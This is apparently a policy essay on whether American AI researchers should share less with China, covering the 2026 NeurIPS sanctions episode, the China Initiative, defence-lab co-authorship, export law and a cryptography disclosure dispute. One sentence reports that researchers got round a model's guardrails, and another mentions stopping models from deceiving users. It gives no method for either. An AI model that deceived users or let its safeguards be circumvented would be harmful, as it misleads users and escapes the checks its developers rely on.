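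In March 2026 NeurIPS briefly seemed to exclude many Chinese institutions. Its San Diego-based foundation published a handbook on 23 March that tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a government database that listed dozens of Chinese organisations, including the telecommunications company Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for the conference.

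The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body that funds scientists' travel, announced its own response on 27 March. CAST said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026, or count papers there as representative achievements in applications for its projects. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS soon reversed course. The organisers said the restriction applied only to the US list of specially designated nationals, which is much narrower than the database. NeurIPS apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations.

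CAST did not change its position after the apology. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes a Chinese scientist who said that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Chinese scientific bodies began discussing how to make domestic conferences more competitive. But the break was not complete, since the organising committee for the meeting, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

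The original rule would have done little to stop transfer to China. Huawei's engineers could still have read every NeurIPS paper, while researchers elsewhere would have seen less of Huawei's work. That loss would have mattered because China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, according to an analysis that The Wire China cites.

### The cost of suspicion

American efforts to stop transfer through people have also had drawbacks. The US Justice Department began the best-known of them, the China Initiative, in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics were about failure to disclose Chinese funding or posts rather than theft. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants by late 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter, though many of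 the others were abroad and out of reach.

Some of the convictions under the US Justice Department's China Initiative were serious. In December 2021 a jury found the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese origin, guilty of lying to investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan. A month later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It said it had found no prejudice in its decisions to prosecute, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

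Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Years later, a computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that he could hardly find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worried about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities." The two scientists' accounts are individual impressions, but an analysis of 1.4 million papers by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney found that AI collaboration between the US and China peaked in 2019.

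*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, uses CVs and publication records from across the sciences to compare how Chinese and other researchers' behaviour changed as US-China tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2% to 6%.

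Scientists in China also began citing American work much less, while Americans cited Chinese work as often as before. Yet Flynn and colleagues found no fall in the average productivity of researchers in China. Most of them may no longer have depended heavily on American papers. In the First World War, the loss of foreign journals hurt the best scientists most, and the average could hide similar losses in China, although scientists there could still read American papers.

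Flynn and colleagues cover all of science up to 2019, so their percentages may not apply to AI today. But their results show how suspicion can backfire, because the United States loses researchers it would otherwise have kept.

### Ties with defence laboratories

There is also a good case for scrutiny, particularly of joint research with the Chinese military. In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) found 1,793 papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that American institutions had written with laboratories that China officially designates for defence work. The papers involved 45 of these laboratories, and American federal agencies had helped to fund at least 313 of the papers.

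Some of the partners are hard to defend as ordinary academic contacts. The National Key Laboratory of Computational Physics, which is a partner on 62 of the papers, belongs to an institute that models nuclear weapons. China's main missile design and production organisation helps run a welding laboratory that is a partner on 102. Stoff and colleagues expected such papers to become rarer after years of official warnings, but found only a modest fall in 2024.

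The study puts the federal funding involved at $943.5 million or more, the total value of the grants that the 313 papers acknowledge. That is about $3 million per paper, but one grant often supports many papers and several researchers, so the joint work itself probably cost far less. Stoff and colleagues stress, however, that their total is incomplete because some papers don't name their grants. They also accept that co-authorship is a crude measure, since it doesn't show what the partners exchanged, and they don't accuse any of the American institutions of breaking the law.

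The study has limited bearing on AI. A third of the papers involve three laboratories that specialise in materials for military aircraft and missiles, and its examples of federally funded work cover several fields, including AI. The study also does not show that the Chinese laboratories gained a capability they would otherwise have lacked. Still, working with a weapons laboratory for years can pass on far more than a published paper does, and American taxpayers have little reason to fund such collaboration.

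Universities can look into such partners without treating their own Chinese staff as suspects. Stoff and colleagues found that only two of the 45 laboratories keep the word "defence" in their English names, so a university often needs someone who can read the Chinese ones.

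## Whether AI researchers should publish less

Some people want AI researchers to publish less in order to protect America's lead over China. Others would want it even if China had no AI industry, because they fear that developers everywhere are racing to build systems they can't yet control. To justify withholding research on China's account, either group needs four premises:

1. Published methods reach Chinese developers, who can use them.
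2. Those developers would not soon get the methods in some other way.
3. Their gain does harm, through military use or through a closer race that leaves less time for safety work.
4. Withholding the methods costs less than the harm it prevents.

If any one of these premises is false for a given piece of research, the case for withholding it fails. Hannas and Chang documented access to foreign work, which is part of the first premise, but did not recommend limits on publication.

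### Can Chinese developers use what they read?

The best Chinese labs can use published research, as DeepSeek's use of foreign methods shows. Sceptics rightly answer that a paper leaves out tacit knowledge and doesn't provide chips, but how much that matters depends on the expertise and chips the reader already has.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that different parts of a publication help different groups. Skilled groups gain most from the idea, because they can write the code themselves. Less skilled groups need the code, and groups that can't afford to train a model need the weights. A skilled Chinese laboratory therefore gets much of what it wants from the idea alone. It may value an idea that saves computing power more than an American rival would, because American export rules limit the chips Chinese laboratories can buy.

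### Would they get the methods anyway?

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that someone would acquire even without publication. They argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. China's best laboratories are now too capable to fall in that zone for much of AI. DeepSeek, for example, built R1 without a paper on o1 to work from. Shevlane and Dafoe concede that state actors "may be the most difficult to impact".

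A Chinese developer can also hire people who know the method, or train its model on an American model's answers. US officials accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the dates made it unlikely. Even if the officials were right, publishing fewer papers would not have prevented it.

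Defenders of restraint can reply that some ideas are much harder to find than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's most capable scientists could make the discovery. Publishing such an idea could save a rival years. But few results are likely to be this hard to find, and a laboratory that has just made a discovery is a poor judge of how long others would need to make it.

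Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, which researchers often make, that withholding a paper is pointless because someone else will publish the same thing. They want each researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good answer to an American researcher when the others who might publish are also American. It works less well when a laboratory in Hangzhou or Beijing is about to publish, because American publication norms do not bind that laboratory.

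### Does the gain do harm?

Publishing research with an obvious military use, such as guiding a missile, is fairly clearly harmful. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, noted that he had heard nobody call for open-sourcing the code of autonomous weapons. He added that most basic AI research isn't specific to one application. A better training method could improve both hospital software and targeting software in China, so anyone who wants to withhold it on military grounds has to weigh the harm against the medical benefit.

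Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also made the main argument about the race, which is that openness makes it closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. The leader then has little time to stop and make its system safe. In his example, a finished AI needs six more months of work on controls. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

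Bostrom's argument applies to a race between any AI companies, whether Chinese or American. He listed the Chinese company Baidu with Google, Facebook and Microsoft as firms that regularly presented their latest work. A lead over China gives an American company time for safety work only if other American companies aren't close behind, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all near the front at the end of 2026. A company that keeps its methods secret may gain on its American rivals too, but nothing obliges it to spend the extra time on safety.

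Bostrom thought openness did less harm in the early years, because anything published then would have spread anyway by the time systems became dangerous. That defence of openness has weakened since 2016, though how much depends on how soon one expects such systems. He also saw some good in a closer race, because it makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Overall, he leaned towards thinking that a closer race raises the risk of catastrophe, but called his conclusions tentative.

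Many people in AI safety similarly want developers to share safety research freely but advanced capability research less so. They have never all agreed on this. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement among them and wrote that the fear of concentrating power over advanced AI in a few hands was justified.

### Is withholding worth the cost?

A company that hides a method from DeepSeek also hides it from American universities and start-ups, which then spend time and chips rediscovering it. Bostrom's best guess was that a developer who is more open about basic research speeds up AI as a whole. Slower American research is a drawback for supporters of restraint who want America to stay ahead, but those who fear the race itself might welcome it.

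Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. Bostrom argued that developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get clearer feedback on abilities. Outsiders can correct that bias. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets people see which projects a laboratory is running and hold it to account. A company could preserve some of this scrutiny by letting outsiders test its models and read its plans while keeping its training method secret. But outsiders who find a fault will often need to know how the company trained the model to explain the fault.

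Publishing less can also make it harder to recruit researchers, who build their reputations by publishing. Bostrom expected this to matter most to the most talented young ones. The United States has much to lose, since most of the Chinese researchers who moved there have stayed. A rich company can make up for a ban on publishing with high pay and plenty of chips, which a university can't offer.

The case for openness is clearest for safety research. If an American laboratory finds a method to stop models from deceiving their users and keeps it secret, Chinese laboratories will go on releasing models without it, and people all over the world use those models. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. That condition can be hard to meet. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from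 human preferences, partly as safety work. Developers later used it to turn raw language models into useful chatbots.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They think well-established procedures for deciding what to withhold would help, because laboratories could not then use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

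The losses from withholding research are large for a general training method that thousands of people could build on, but much smaller for a narrow finding that few people need, such as a way around one model's safeguards.

### Misuse by anyone and gains by one state

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about misuse by anyone, including criminals and propagandists. If withholding a model's code and weights stopped 95 of 100 groups that wanted to use it for fraud, a laboratory worried about fraud could call that a success. This would not reassure a laboratory worried about the Chinese state, because a well-funded state is likely to be among the other five.

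When researchers publish a software flaw, the maker can usually repair it within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to defend against, and give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A company can still start checking such calls, but there is no comparable fix when a rival state acquires a better training method. In that respect the method resembles another of their examples, the design of a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build better bunkers against nuclear weapons.

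A measure against foreigners can also fail to stop misuse. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It acted after Amazon reported that researchers had got round Mythos 5's guardrails, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). A ban on foreigners would not have stopped an American criminal from using the same method.

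### Intermediate policies

A laboratory has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Whittlestone and Ovadya classify them by what the laboratory releases, when, and to whom.

Suppose an American company finds a training method that halves the computing power needed for a given result. If the company keeps the method secret, a departing employee will take it to a Chinese rival in the fourth month. The rival has enough chips to use it immediately.

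| Policy | When the rival has the method | What other American researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Month 0 | The method and a model to test |
| Publish the paper, withhold the weights | Month 0 | The method only |
| Delay everything by three months | Month 3 | Everything in month 3 |
| Delay everything by a year | Month 4 | Everything in month 12 |
| Share with vetted readers | Month 4, or earlier if a reader leaks it | Full details, for the few who pass vetting |
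| Publish the result without the method | Month 4, or earlier if the news prompts a search | A claim they can't check |
| Publish only the safety work | Month 4, or earlier if the papers give hints | Safety findings |

Delaying publication by a year is worse for America than delaying it by three months. The rival would have the method after four months even without publication, so the longer delay holds it back by only one more month. For the remaining eight months, the rival has the method while most American researchers do not.

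Withholding a model's weights can stop weaker groups for a time, but it does nothing to stop China. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. Within months, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their version.

Publishing only safety work is practical when a finding can be explained on its own, such as a test for deception. It is harder when a new method causes the safety problem, because explaining the problem may reveal the method.

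If the company is right to hold this method back at all, the best compromise looks like a delay of about three months, with a few outside reviewers given access in the meantime. In practice, the company wouldn't know when the method would leak, which is a reason to keep delays short and to publish as soon as a rival is found to have it.

### What American law leaves to researchers

Researchers and their employers can make nearly all of these choices themselves. In September 1985, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting open science, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, which excludes proprietary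 research and product development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government is supposed to classify it. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive.

The Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, exclude most unclassified technology and software once someone has published it for anyone to read, with exceptions such as some encryption software. They also exclude the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. A company might therefore need a licence to send an unpublished method to one laboratory in Beijing, but not to post it publicly online.

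Under these rules, a paper that only approved people may read doesn't count as published. A university that shared its papers only with vetted readers could lose the protection of both exclusions. If the work involved controlled technology, the university might then need a licence to discuss that work with its own foreign students.

Neither exclusion covers chips or the secret weights of a closed model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced controls on the weights of the largest closed models but exempted open-weight ones, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce issues export controls on advanced computing chips*. Officials judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the threats, Caixin Global reported in *Detailed explanation of new US export controls on AI chips* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May,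 before companies had to comply.

### What laboratories and governments do now

The leading American laboratories had begun to withhold methods well before 2026. In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, computing power and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. It also kept the method behind o1 secret in September 2024. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Outsiders can't tell how much safety motivates such decisions, because secrecy also protects profits.

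Laboratories sometimes also vet a model's users. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The US government supports open weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models but left each developer to decide what to release. In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, which explicitly does not restrict open models after release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). One argument for this policy is competition for users. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in *Two Loops* (2026) that American developers could lose the race for users worldwide even if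 their best models stayed slightly ahead.

The Chinese government has started to consider what it might lose through openness. In July 2026, Ministry of Commerce officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to a Reuters report summarised in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026).

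On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft is milder than the July talks suggested. It leaves out technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, cites analysts who say that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and must prevent core technology from leaking out. American officials have long made a similar argument for protecting US technology.

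On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). This suggests that Chinese developers may need official clearance for new open releases, whereas an American developer can usually take a method out of export control by publishing it. If Beijing withheld clearance, American researchers would find it harder to argue that a Chinese laboratory was about to publish the same method anyway.

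### The cryptography dispute

Some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies have weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI discovered independently, in tests of models they had not released. Attackers who learned the details could do serious harm. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked American laboratories to pause such work, but that it was unclear whether all of them had.

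Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, objected to slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, so she and the companies largely agree. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field.

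The case for withholding is strong here because skilled attackers anywhere could use a published attack, and the harm would be obvious. But the secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a Chinese laboratory with models some months behind could soon do the same. By announcing that the weaknesses exist, the companies also told rivals that a search would succeed. And according to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, which withholding publication can't prevent.

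Even a few months would be useful, though, because systems can move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The change won't protect messages that eavesdroppers have already recorded.

Anthropic has been more open about attacks that don't threaten systems in use. In July 2026 it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. On 30 November it published findings on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newer cryptographic standards. Goldwasser wrote that the new quantum attack would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems.

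The same reasoning is a much weaker argument for withholding a general training method from China. Defenders can replace a cipher while an attack on it stays secret. A laboratory that withholds a training method has no comparable flaw to fix, so the delay makes the world safer only if someone uses the time, for instance to do the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example.
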